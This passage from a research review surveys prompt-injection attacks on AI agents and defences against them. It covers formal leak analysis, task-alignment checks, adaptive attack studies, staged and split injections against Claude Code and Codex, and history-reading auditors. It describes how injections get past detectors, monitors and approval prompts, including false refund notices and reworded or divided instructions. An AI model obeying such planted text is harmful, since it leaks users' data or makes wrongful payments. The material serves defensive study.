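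Narrower tools can help. If the assistant had a separate tool that could email only Dana, the fence could withdraw the general email tool and leave the Dana-only tool available. The theorem would then cover any injection that calls a withdrawn tool, but not one that gets the assistant to send Dana something she should not see.

An agent that handles one request after another eventually needs its tools back. Dongol shows that returning them while an old email is still in the context causes a leak. Returning them is safe in a fresh session that keeps nothing from the outside text.

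The fence also relies on the single-call assumption. If a model follows a longer set of injected instructions, it might overwrite the text of a planned reply with private data, which the plan itself would then send. The fence prevents this only if the system also discards everything the injected steps have written and blocks the reads they attempt.

### Verdicts on other defences

Dongol applied the same definition to small models of other defences, assuming the worst possible behaviour from the language model.

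| Defence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Leaks | The model may obey marked text; the agent is secure only if the model honours the marks |
| Planner and reader, no tags | Leaks | The reader can copy private notes into a reply that the plan then sends |
| Planner and reader, with tags | Secure | The monitor refuses any reply computed from private notes, including an honest one |
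| Planner and reader, with tags, where the plan branches on the reader's answer | Leaks | The outsider learns about the notes from which of two harmless messages arrives |
| Approval of a tool | Leaks | An injected call can use the approval first |
| Approval of an exact call | Secure if the outsider cannot observe timing | Only the approved message can go out |

The conclusion about branching applies to tags that track data but not the conditions that determine which branch runs. CaMeL has a stricter mode that also tags those conditions and should close the leak, but Dongol did not model it. FIDES deliberately permits such leaks because Costa and colleagues judged that preventing them would block nearly every outgoing call once an agent had read private data.

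Some of the results support the reasoning behind the trifecta. One agent that summarises email is secure with only the inbox tool or only a tool for fetching web pages, but leaks when it has both. A developer therefore cannot show that an agent is safe by testing its tools one at a time.

These verdicts cover only leaks. The theory does not address an injection that makes the agent delete files or pay a stranger without revealing anything. Dongol also excludes systems of several agents, side channels such as message length, malicious tools in general, and tools whose replies depend on what the agent sends them, such as a search engine run by the attacker. The theory gives no probabilities, so it does not help a developer compare a model that obeys one injection in ten with one that obeys one in a million.

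The theorem's largest omission is the ordinary agent loop. An agent such as Codex has no plan before it starts reading, so there is no reference agent to compare it with. A developer can still take tools away from such an agent after it first reads untrusted content, but the theorem does not cover that case.

### Whether an action serves the user's task

Another kind of action check doesn't depend on where the data came from. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to extract the user's goals from her request and test each later instruction and tool call against them. The model scores each one from 0 to 1 for its contribution to each goal. If the scores add up to zero, Task Shield blocks the call and reminds the agent what the user wanted. Sending private data to a stranger contributes nothing to a meeting summary, so the check should stop it even if the planted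 email asks for it politely.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Task Shield reduced the success rate of the benchmark's main attack from 47.69% to 2.07%. The agent completed 69.79% of its tasks under attack, up from 50.08% with no defence. With the defence, attacks succeeded most often in the banking setting, at 6.25%, perhaps partly because paying the wrong account can look much like paying the right one.

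The O'Reilly article opposes this kind of design because a second model that reads the agent's reasoning or the outside text can be misled in the same way as the first. Fixed code avoids that risk but cannot judge whether an unexpected step is useful. ROPE combines the two, using a model to write the rules before any outside text arrives and code to enforce them.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) argues that the check should separate what prompted an action from what authorises it. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. A search result gives the agent the file's name but also contains a request to send a copy to a stranger. Outside text prompts both actions. The file's name fills in a detail of the task the user authorised, while the request would extend the agent's authority to a new recipient.

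Security engineers call the underlying fault the confused deputy problem, in which someone without permission tricks a program into using its own permissions on their behalf. A defence should therefore not treat every action prompted by outside text as an attack, because many legitimate tasks depend on details that the agent can only discover while working.

SARA, the system in the paper, uses a separate model to note when a tool result urges an action, without deciding whether the text is malicious. Before a call with real effects, SARA must find support for the goal, the sequence of steps and the inputs in the user's request and the results of earlier authorised calls. An address that first appeared in an injected request gains no authority by appearing again later. In the four main tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time. SARA still depends on a model's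 judgement about what the user's words authorise, so that rate is not guaranteed.

### Asking the user

When automatic rules can't determine whether an action is allowed, most of these systems ask the user. She knows what she meant by her request, and an attacker cannot approve an action on her behalf. This works only if the system asks her the right question and she reads it.

Dongol's verdicts on approval show how much it matters what exactly the user approves. Suppose she approves a reply, and the system treats this as permission to send the next email, whatever it contains. If the model follows an injected instruction before sending the reply, it can email private data to an outsider. That email also uses up the approval, so her reply is never sent. If she instead approves the exact recipient and text, an injected call can succeed only by sending the message she approved.

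Requiring approval of the exact message does not help if the user approves the wrong one. Dongol treats her decision as trusted, but she may see a false address for the meeting's organiser and have no reason to doubt it. Meta gives the example of a user who confirms a warning without reading it. Costa and colleagues share Willison's worry about constant approval requests, and add that these give attackers a chance to manipulate the user directly.

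Users find it harder to read requests carefully when malicious ones are rare. If one request in 10,000 came from an attack and a user answered 50 a day, she would see a malicious one about every 200 days. Limits such as the purchasing agent's $10,000 threshold reduce the number of requests but let smaller payments through without review.

Meta concedes that asking a person may be disruptive or ineffective when an agent works in the background, and it is studying whether other AI agents could supervise instead. Anthropic's Claude Code already has an auto mode that replaces many permission requests with automated checks. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that auto mode became the default for individual subscribers and teams in 2026.

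## Whether learned defences hold against an attacker who adapts to them

Spotlighting, detectors and injection-resistant training all rely on a model reacting correctly to text an attacker wrote. Supporters of these learned defences cite low attack success rates, such as the 1% that RAISED reached on AgentDojo. People who favour isolation reply that such rates mostly measure old attacks. An attacker who fails against a new defence can study it and try something else.

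### Why a fixed test set overstates security

In a static evaluation, researchers run a fixed set of attacks, A, against a defence and report the average success rate:

static rate = average of s(a) over every attack a in A,

where s(a) is how often attack a succeeds against that defence. An adaptive attacker tries many attacks and keeps the best one, so the rate that matters to the defender is

adaptive rate = highest s(a) over every attack a in B,

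where B contains every attack the attacker can find with the time and money available. If B includes everything in A, the adaptive rate can never be lower than the static one. It is often much higher, because developers tend to design their defences around attacks like those in A.

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, reworded one attack on GPT-4o in five ways and ran each version ten times. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100% and averaged 52%. An attacker who tried three of the five versions, chosen at random, would succeed at least once 96% of the time. Five versions of one attack are too few for a precise estimate, but a benchmark with only the weakest version would have made GPT-4o look perfectly secure.

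A fixed attack's success rate can also be low for reasons unrelated to the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would look nearly perfect against that attack.

Researchers working on image classifiers met this problem years earlier, when many defences against doctored images did well against fixed attacks and then failed against new ones. Ma and colleagues point to a 2020 study that broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tested them against adaptive attacks. The result of an adaptive test therefore depends on how hard the attacker tries, and designers may not try hard enough to break their own work.

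### Twelve defences attacked again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known adaptive test of language-model defences. The team, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. For each defence, they chose the automated methods they thought most likely to work. These methods try an attack and use the result to improve the next one. The team also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents in AgentDojo.

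They tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo with an automated search.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect injections | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 71% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections | 96% |
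| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. The researchers also defeated StruQ and DataSentinel in every case they tried, on simpler tasks without tools.

MELON tries to avoid judging the outside text directly by running the agent twice. The first run uses the user's request, and MELON records the tool calls. The second run uses the same tool results but replaces the request with a harmless one to summarise them. If a tool call appears in both runs, MELON attributes it to the outside text. In the inbox task, the agent has a reason to email Dana only in the first run. If it tries to email the outsider in both runs, the planted message is probably responsible.

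MELON works only if the injection affects both runs. The search found injections that triggered the attacker's tool call only in the first run, even when it was given no information about MELON. The hidden second run therefore gave less protection than its designers expected, and almost none once the attacker knew about it.

On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. The contestants produced 265 successful injections against spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON. These counts depend on how many people tried, so they are not a ranking of the defences.

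The automated results do not rank the defences either. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure where they could, and they warn that the numbers are not necessarily comparable, so PIGuard's 71% is weak evidence that it is better than the other detectors. They also tested only the delimiting form of spotlighting.

Their attackers also had advantages that a stranger sending an email would usually lack. When attacking a detector, the search had access to the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which shows whether a change has helped even when the attack still fails. The researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence, not how much computation that would take. The study is strong evidence against the low attack success rates published for learned defences, but none of the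 twelve defences it tested isolates the planner or applies fixed rules to tool calls.

### Tests with less informed attackers

Ma and colleagues repeated part of this work with an attacker much closer to a real outsider, who learns only whether an injection succeeded. The attacker doesn't know the defence or the user's request, and so needs one injection that works across several requests. A language model revises the injection six times. These are the results for four defences on GPT-4o-mini.

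| Defence | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter, a sanitiser | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT, which limits actions but uses a model as a judge | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Tests with fixed attacks again underestimated the risk, but adaptive attacks succeeded far less often than in the 2025 study. Success rates also depended on the agent. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks on PIGuard succeeded only 4.6% of the time. Attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 52.4% of the time, so even the defeated detectors stopped many attacks.

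The remaining attacks were concentrated in tasks where the user let outside text determine what the agent should do, for example by asking it to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time on these tasks, compared with 17.3% on tasks the user had fully specified. The agent is supposed to follow instructions from the page in the first kind of task, so a malicious instruction can look like ordinary content.

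CaMeL and ROPE largely held in the same tests, because rewording an injection doesn't change where a value came from. Ma and several co-authors designed ROPE, which is a reason for caution. However, two of the group also helped design PIGuard and DRIFT, so the defences they broke were not all rivals' work.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven learned defences on two small open models. The researchers averaged the success rates of the most successful attack on each defence. This average rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of adapting, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

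### Training against a more varied attacker

He and colleagues also make the best case so far for training as a defence. They accept that existing training fails against new attacks, but blame the narrow range of examples. Adding examples from an automated attacker did not fix this, because the attacker kept reusing the few methods that worked and the model learned to reject those. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks against the trained model rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

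The RETA method rewards the attacker for finding successful injections that differ from earlier ones. It also trains the agent to reason before each tool call about whether the call follows from the user's request. Task Shield leaves a similar check to a separate model. The attacker can rewrite an email as often as it likes, but this doesn't change the user's request, which the agent checks each call against.

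RETA kept the success rate of all six adaptive attacks below 10%, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models. A trained defence therefore does not necessarily collapse as soon as an attacker adapts. But He and colleagues chose and ran the attacks themselves, as the designers of the thirteen image defences had done. Outsiders who know how RETA works still need to try to break it.

### Newer models and stronger attackers

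The largest models have also become harder to attack. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, the best automated method succeeded in 45.2% of runs against Qwen3-4B but only 4.7% against GPT-5. Attacks optimised on the small model using its internal calculations succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker therefore can't reliably develop attacks on a small free model and use them against a leading one.

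The same 4.7% result is less reassuring when counted by task. Across four runs of the attack search, at least one attempt worked on 30% of the combinations of user task and attacker goal. The attacker's ability also made a large difference. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote the attacks instead of GPT-5, the success rate against GPT-5 was 0.4%.

A public contest found a similar difference between attempts and scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Participants had to make the agent do something harmful, usually without revealing it to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants succeeded at least once against every model, including a 70-billion-parameter version of SecAlign.

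Contest participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, an average of over 300 per scenario, and succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. The model did resist attack, since nobody broke the other 24. But successes continued at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they needed to cause. The researchers still call for defences outside the model.

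By autumn 2026, injections from the contest had become much less effective. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that the injections succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. However, this was another static evaluation, because it replayed injections that people had written for older models.

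Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore built a new attacker from teams of AI agents that share notes while they search for injections. They tested it on four versions of Gemini and several open models in 100 invented scenarios. Its more capable versions could reliably make agents follow instructions in tool results, including agents running on models that had seemed robust. Every model's resistance fell significantly as the attacker became more capable. So a low attack success rate may become out of date as attackers get better models, even if the defended model doesn't change.

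Two features of the experiment limit what we can infer from it about actual harm. The attacker's goal was a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task, such as recording health data while the agent booked a tutoring session. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to measure whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source, separately from whether it recognises danger. A model might obey a harmless instruction and still refuse to send a password to a stranger. They also switched off Gemini's outside safeguards, so the results apply to the models, not the products Google sells.

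### Checks that don't depend on wording

*The Framing Gap* compares learned defences with fixed rules on one task. An agent holds a secret that it is allowed to send only to one trusted site. The user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains text meant to make the agent send the secret elsewhere. GPT-4o resisted all ten plainly worded kinds of attack, but two reworded versions of the same leak succeeded every time.

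Rahman and Kim then tested defences with reworded attacks on an agent running on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Separate input channel for the page | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% |
| Allow-list of destinations | 0% |
| Planner and reader | 0% |

Rahman and Kim do not rank the top three results, because each comes from a single run, and two runs with identical settings elsewhere in the study gave success rates of 31.9% and 40.0%. SecAlign was also tested outside its intended use, since its developers trained it for text tasks, not tool calls. It stopped all 20 attempts at a standard attack it was built to resist, so a faulty set-up probably doesn't explain its failure here.

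The two zeros follow from the designs, because an allow-list blocks every unapproved destination, whatever the page contains, and the reader never holds the secret. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that these results confirm a definition more than they reveal something new. The results also cover only this kind of leak. A reader can still return a false summary, and an allow-list fails if an attacker controls an approved address, as Noma's researchers did with Salesforce's expired domain.

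Moving a check from the text to the action is not enough on its own. Rahman and Kim tested a guard that searched outgoing data for the exact text of the secret. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 56.7% of trials without the guard and 50.0% with it, because the model could send the secret in another form. The guard checked the action but still relied on matching text that the attacker could alter, whereas the allow-list checked only the destination.

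Some learned defences did well in the same study. A separate model flagged all 80 attacked pages and no clean ones, but Rahman and Kim call this an upper bound because they had told the model exactly what kind of request to look for. They did not test injections designed to hide from it. ChatGPT resisted attacks from the study in all 48 valid trials, although some of those attacks had succeeded every time against GPT-4o when the researchers reached the model directly. They could not tell which part of the product stopped the attacks, and they did not revise the attacks to get past ChatGPT. No failures in 48 trials is also compatible with a failure rate of up to 7.4%.

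### Injections on real pages and in real emails

How much adaptive attacks matter in practice depends on how skilled the attackers are. Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors are easy to deploy and can stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attempts. If nearly all real attackers are unsophisticated, a detector that an expert can beat may still prevent most of the harm.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that many attackers rely on simple methods. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports confirmed injections on thousands of web pages. Most came from a fairly small set of recurring templates, though there were also many rare variants. A detector trained on those templates should catch most copies of them.

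But attackers do have serious goals. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October, another security company, Barracuda, found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant (Mascellino, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, 2026). The planted email in the inbox example is no longer hypothetical. These findings do not show how often agents obeyed such text.

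Surveys are also biased towards widespread injections, because a crude one that appears on thousands of pages is easy to find, while a careful one sent to a single company may never reach a researcher. The templates show which injections are common, but those may not be the ones that cause the most damage.

An unskilled attacker can also adapt an attack written by someone more skilled. Rahman and Kim wrote 13 attacks from scratch, and all of them failed in 130 trials. Small variations on one working attack did much better in the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, succeeding in 21 of 41 scenarios and against nine models. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking AI agents, which could also spread expert methods. Wide circulation helps defenders too, because they can train a detector on a template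 once they have seen it. The danger is greatest between an attack's first use and that update.

### What evidence would settle the disagreement

A decisive experiment would test all four kinds of defence on the same model and tasks, against the same attackers, who would have full details of each defence. It would report the share of scenarios broken after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, as well as the rate per attempt. It would also count false summaries and altered payment details, which isolation alone does not prevent. If the share broken under learned defences levelled off at a low value, and stayed there when the attackers switched to better models, the case for relying on those defences would be much stronger. Google DeepMind's results suggest otherwise, but they do not include isolated agents for comparison.

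Companies would also need to publish how often injections succeed against agents in ordinary use, including attempts users never notice, because laboratory tests cannot measure this.

Some of the necessary testing has begun. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes repeated rounds of the public contest and a three-week bug bounty with large prizes for indirect injections. The bounty targets production agents, so participants have to get past the software around the model as well as the model. If skilled attackers competing for prizes rarely succeed, that will be better evidence of security than a perfect score on AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

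## Attacks spread over several steps of one task

An attacker can also adapt by dividing an attack into steps that each look harmless. In the refund case described earlier, the user had asked an agent to reconcile a shop's refunds with its orders, payments and returns. The payment tool's response to the first refund included a false notice that an earlier refund on a different order had never reached the customer, so the agent refunded that order a second time.

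This would be hard to prevent with a check at any single moment. An entry check runs on the notice before the agent has proposed the extra payment, and the notice contains no command and looks like one a real payment system might send. A review of the finished run has all the evidence but comes after the money has gone. A check of the payment alone comes at the right time but would find a real order, the correct amount and the right customer. To catch the error, a check has to run just before the payment and examine why the agent believed it owed the money.

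### Staged attacks on Claude Code and Codex

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark to test such checks. They began with 320 clean runs each of Claude Code and Codex, covering eight kinds of work such as handling orders, reviewing code and managing computer systems. For each run, an automated search proposed injections suited to the task and specified the outcome the attacker wanted. The agent then repeated the task with the injected text as the only deliberate change.

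The researchers kept an attack if it achieved its outcome through at least two causally linked steps while the agent carried on with the user's work. They kept at most one attack per clean run, which left 240 against Claude Code and 239 against Codex, each paired with its clean run. Of these 479 attacks, 62 took two steps, 237 took three and 180 took four or more. In 387 of the attacks, the agent still delivered the complete piece of work, although its contents could be wrong.

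The benchmark divides these runs into 3,112 pending actions. Each is a message or tool call that would send something out, make a lasting change or deliver a result. An auditor, meaning a check that reads the history before each action, receives the starting context I, the history so far P and the pending action b, and returns

f(I, P, b) ∈ {pass, block}.

The auditor does not see the agent's private reasoning, the action's result or anything that happens later. The correct answer is "block" for the 1,140 actions that advance an attack and "pass" for the other 1,972, many of which come from attacked runs. An attacked run contains an average of 2.4 actions that should be blocked, so an auditor that misses one may still be able to block a later one. But in the refund case, blocking the final report would not recover the money.

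### What an attacker gains from extra steps

Liu and colleagues kept only successful attacks, so their benchmark cannot show whether staged attacks succeed more often than simple ones. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison. It has 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments and five types of attack, two of which come from a malicious user. The type closest to a staged attack leads the agent to the harmful action through intermediate steps that seem to belong to its task. The table compares it with AgentDojo's standard attack, which uses a single message. In the last column, a detector also scans tool results as they arrive.

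| Model | Single-message attack | Multi-step attack | Multi-step attack, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 6.9% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Nearly every single-message attack on GPT-5.1 failed, but about a fifth of the longer attacks succeeded. Length may not explain the whole difference, because the longer attacks also adapted to the agent's responses during the run, which the attackers in Liu and colleagues' study could not do. When Jiang and colleagues varied the two factors separately on GPT-4o and Qwen-3, allowing more steps helped the attacker more than allowing more rounds of revision.

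AgentLAB concludes that defences built for single-message attacks transfer poorly to longer ones. Repeating the user's request at every step helped little, cutting the attack success rate against GPT-5.1 only from 21.5% to 20.8%. But the detector stopped most of these attacks, so screening can still work when the steps contain recognisable instructions. AgentLAB does not report how often the detector interfered with harmless tasks. In tests of AgentSentry, a defence described below, a detector of the same type intervened in 61–65% of harmless tasks.

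An attacker can also split the instruction itself. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would reassemble an instruction from two incomplete pieces, using 81 combinations of user task and attacker goal on each of seven models, in email, GitHub and Slack environments. The split attacks succeeded 61.4% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for complete instructions refined through the same kind of search. When the pieces were in separate tool results, the split attacks succeeded 40.7% or 47.6% of the time on average, depending on the amount of surrounding text.

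These averages hide large differences between models. When the pieces were in separate results, the attack succeeded up to 96.3% of the time on Ministral-3-14B, a small open model, but never on GPT-5.6-Luna, the newest OpenAI model in the test. The search also had access to all of the target agent's tool calls and could run the agent up to 129 times per attack, which an outsider usually cannot do.

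Lee and colleagues did not test any defences, but they did take successful attacks on four models and remove one of the two pieces. Between 0 and 29% of the attacks still worked, depending on the model and environment, so a filter that caught only one piece would often stop the attack. But neither piece contains the whole instruction, so a filter that reads each tool result separately may have little to recognise.

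Longer tasks do not always favour the attacker, because Rashidi found that the agent may finish before it reads the planted text. Among the runs that did reach the injection, GPT-4o-mini followed it in 12 of 18 when it was in the first tool result, 4 of 7 when it was in the second and 2 of 7 when it was in the third. These samples are too small to show whether the model resists better later in a task. No attack succeeded from the fourth or fifth position, but the tasks needed only three tool calls. Runs in Liu and colleagues' benchmark average about 25 tool calls, which gives the agent many more chances to read an injection and act on it.

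### Rerunning a step without the suspected instructions

A system can test whether outside text is controlling an agent by removing the suspicious part and checking whether the agent still proposes the same action. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this each time a tool returns a result. It saves the agent's state and reruns the next step several times without carrying out any action. Some reruns use the user's request, while others replace it with a question about whether the outside text is trying to control the agent. *AgentSentry* runs each version with the original text and again with the suspected instructions removed.

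The most direct of its measures is

S = p(a | request, original text) − p(a | request, cleaned text),

where p is the share of reruns in which the agent proposes action a. If S is 1, the action disappears when the suspected instructions do, even though the user's request hasn't changed. In the inbox task, the agent should still propose the email to Dana after the cleaning, but not the one to the outsider. MELON, by contrast, keeps the outside text and changes the request.

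AgentSentry also checks for trends across three successive tool results, in case outside text gains influence gradually. When it detects a takeover, it removes the injected instructions and lets the agent continue. In 560 attacks on AgentDojo's office workspace, an agent running Qwen3-Max completed 92.3% of the user's tasks this way, compared with 55.4% when the researchers set AgentSentry to stop the run instead.

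None of the 949 attacks in the full AgentDojo test succeeded on any of three models, a result compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.39%. Zhang and colleagues then built 96 longer attacks, each spread over 3 to 24 items of content, and 11 succeeded. AgentSentry's protection weakened as the sequences grew longer. It also intervened in 9 of 96 matching tasks that contained no attack.

Half of the longer attacks tried to change who received a message. The other half kept the recipient but tried to make the agent collect and send more information than the user had requested. When the researchers switched off the comparison over time, successful attacks in the second group rose from 7 of 48 to 43 of 48, while the first group changed by one case. In the second group, the final message went to an approved recipient, so the problem was visible only in what the agent had read earlier. This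 is good evidence that a check needs the history as well as the pending action.

AgentSentry is weaker against false facts. In a separate test of attacks designed to evade it, 19 worked on an undefended agent, and 2 of those also got past AgentSentry. Both supplied a false recipient as an ordinary detail, so there was no instruction to remove. The refund notice works in a similar way. Because of the reruns, clean tasks took 38 seconds on average instead of 17 and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

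### Tracing an action back to its evidence

Auditors that read the history check for different things. VIGIL compares each proposed action with the user's stated intent, much as Task Shield does. An extra refund may pass this check because the user's task includes paying refunds.

*ARGUS* instead examines the evidence for an action. Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed it for tasks in which the user leaves details for the agent to find, such as the amount on a bill. They argue that an agent cannot treat outside text purely as data if that text has to determine the agent's next action.

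ARGUS keeps a graph of which texts led to which actions. As new text arrives, a model labels each passage as benign or anomalous. The agent should not rely on an anomalous passage for an action that changes something, though the passage is not necessarily an attack. Before such an action, ARGUS traces each of the action's inputs back to the passages that support it. ARGUS allows the action only if benign passages are enough to support it and it stays within limits drawn from the user's request. Otherwise, ARGUS blocks it and gives the agent a hint about what to verify before trying again.

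Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS with GPT-4o-mini on 320 attacks of their own. It reduced attack success from 28.8% to 3.8%, while the share of clean tasks completed fell from 92.5% to 87.5%. With delimiting, attack success was 34.7%. When the attack writers revised their attacks with full knowledge of ARGUS, success rose only to 5.9%. Without the labelling step, ARGUS treated every tool result as benign, and attack success rose to 25.0%. Passages need separate labels because genuine and false information can arrive in the same tool result, as in the refund case.

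### How Path-Aligned Attribution works

Liu and colleagues' own auditor, Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), accepts that agents must use text an attacker could have written. In their benchmark, a rule that blocked every action drawing on such text would have stopped 84–100% of the legitimate actions. PAA therefore asks what each source contributed to the action and whether the user's task justifies that use. It works in three stages:

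1. A program lists every source in the history and marks those an attacker could write to. A model extracts from the user's message what she asked for and which records she told the agent to rely on.
2. A model divides the pending action into elements, such as the operation, the recipient, the amount and any claim the action depends on. For each element, it identifies what supplied the value and what guided the decision, with quotations.
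3. The program checks that the quotations exist. A model then judges whether the task justifies each use, whether the source materially changed the action and whether other evidence contradicts it.

PAA blocks the action if at least one element has a verified source for which

R ∧ M ∧ ¬J ∧ (D ∨ C)

holds. R means an attacker could write to the source, M that the source materially changed the action, and J that the user's task justifies its use. D means the source steered a decision it had no authority to steer, and C that other visible evidence contradicts it.

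In the refund case, PAA divides the payment into six elements. Copying an amount from the payment tool's response is an ordinary use of data and does not trigger a block. The harmful element is the false notice's claim that the earlier refund never arrived, which also gave the agent its reason to pay. The user's task does not authorize the agent to rely on the notice for this, and the payment record lists the order as already refunded. PAA therefore blocks the payment but allows the two legitimate refunds in the same run, which agree with the records.

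### How well the auditors did

Liu and colleagues ran PAA, ARGUS and VIGIL on the whole benchmark with two models making the judgements. In each cell, the first figure is the share of attack-advancing actions the auditor caught, and the second is its false-block rate.

| Auditor | Model | Claude Code runs | Codex runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAA | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.1% / 6.0% | 86.0% / 7.7% |
| PAA | GPT-5.5 | 88.9% / 21.9% | 67.9% / 14.0% |
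| ARGUS | Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.1% / 32.5% | 47.3% / 15.8% |
| ARGUS | GPT-5.5 | 52.6% / 43.3% | 55.0% / 30.6% |
| VIGIL | Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.4% / 14.1% | 30.7% / 22.6% |
| VIGIL | GPT-5.5 | 19.6% / 14.4% | 15.1% / 11.8% |

The table understates how well ARGUS and VIGIL catch attacks, because neither judges final messages and the researchers counted each missing verdict as a pass. On tool calls alone, ARGUS with Sonnet 5 caught 75% of the calls that advanced an attack in the Claude Code runs and 78% in the Codex runs. But it also blocked 48% and 20% of the legitimate calls, compared with 7% for PAA in both. With GPT-5.5 on Codex, ARGUS caught more than PAA (90% against 77%) but again blocked far more legitimate calls. The test also gave ARGUS no credit for its hints, because the runs were recorded and the agent could not try again.

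The researchers also replayed each run to see where an auditor would first have stopped it. With Sonnet 5, the first action PAA blocked was one that advanced the attack in 87.5% of the attacked Claude Code runs and 88.7% of the attacked Codex runs. PAA interrupted 5–7% of the clean runs in which the agent did more than deliver a final result. It also withheld the finished result in 8–14% of all clean runs, so a low false-block rate per action still affected a noticeable share of users.

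PAA did worst on code review, where it caught between 33% and 78% of the actions that advanced an attack, depending on the model and agent. In more than half of the misses, it judged the injection's effect too small to matter. In about a third, it did not fully trace the injection's influence, typically because it did not connect the agent's final message with a report the attack had already corrupted, even though it had read the whole history.

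The 86% figure comes from a benchmark that contains only successful attacks, so it does not show how common staged attacks are. The test replayed recorded runs, so it could not show what the agents would have done after a block. Liu and colleagues also excluded attacks on the auditor, although the auditor's models read the attacker's text. Adaptive attackers have broken many other defences that rely on a model's judgement, so the result may not hold against someone who knows how PAA works.

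PAA also needs evidence that contradicts a false claim. When its test for contradictions was removed, the share of attack-advancing actions it caught fell by 8 to 27 percentage points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can get past PAA by disguising content that influences the agent's decision as ordinary data, if nothing in the history contradicts it.

### The refund case under isolation and fences

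Liu and colleagues did not test isolated planners or fences, but the designs suggest how each would handle the refund case. An isolated planner writes its program before it reads any records. If the program uses only the returns file and the payment record to decide which refunds to pay, the false notice in the payment tool's response has no effect, however convincing it is.

But a user who asks an agent to reconcile refunds probably wants it to investigate discrepancies, so the planner might include a step that has the reader check whether any refund is still owed. If the reader processes the notice, it may return "yes", and the program would then run the branch that pays. A policy that checks where the order number, amount and payee came from would allow the payment, because all three match genuine records. CaMeL's stricter mode also tracks the conditions that determine which branch runs,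 so it could block the payment. But it might also block the legitimate refunds if they depend on any record an outsider can write to.

A fence would withdraw the refund tool when the agent first read untrusted content. The shop's records include support tickets, so if the agent opened those first, it could not pay any refunds. If the developer treated only the payment tool's responses as untrusted, the agent would pay the first refund and then lose the tool. This would stop both the fraudulent payment and the second legitimate one. If the developer trusted those responses as well, the fence would never take effect. The fence theorem would offer no guarantee in any of these cases, because it covers leaks of private data, not wrongful payments.

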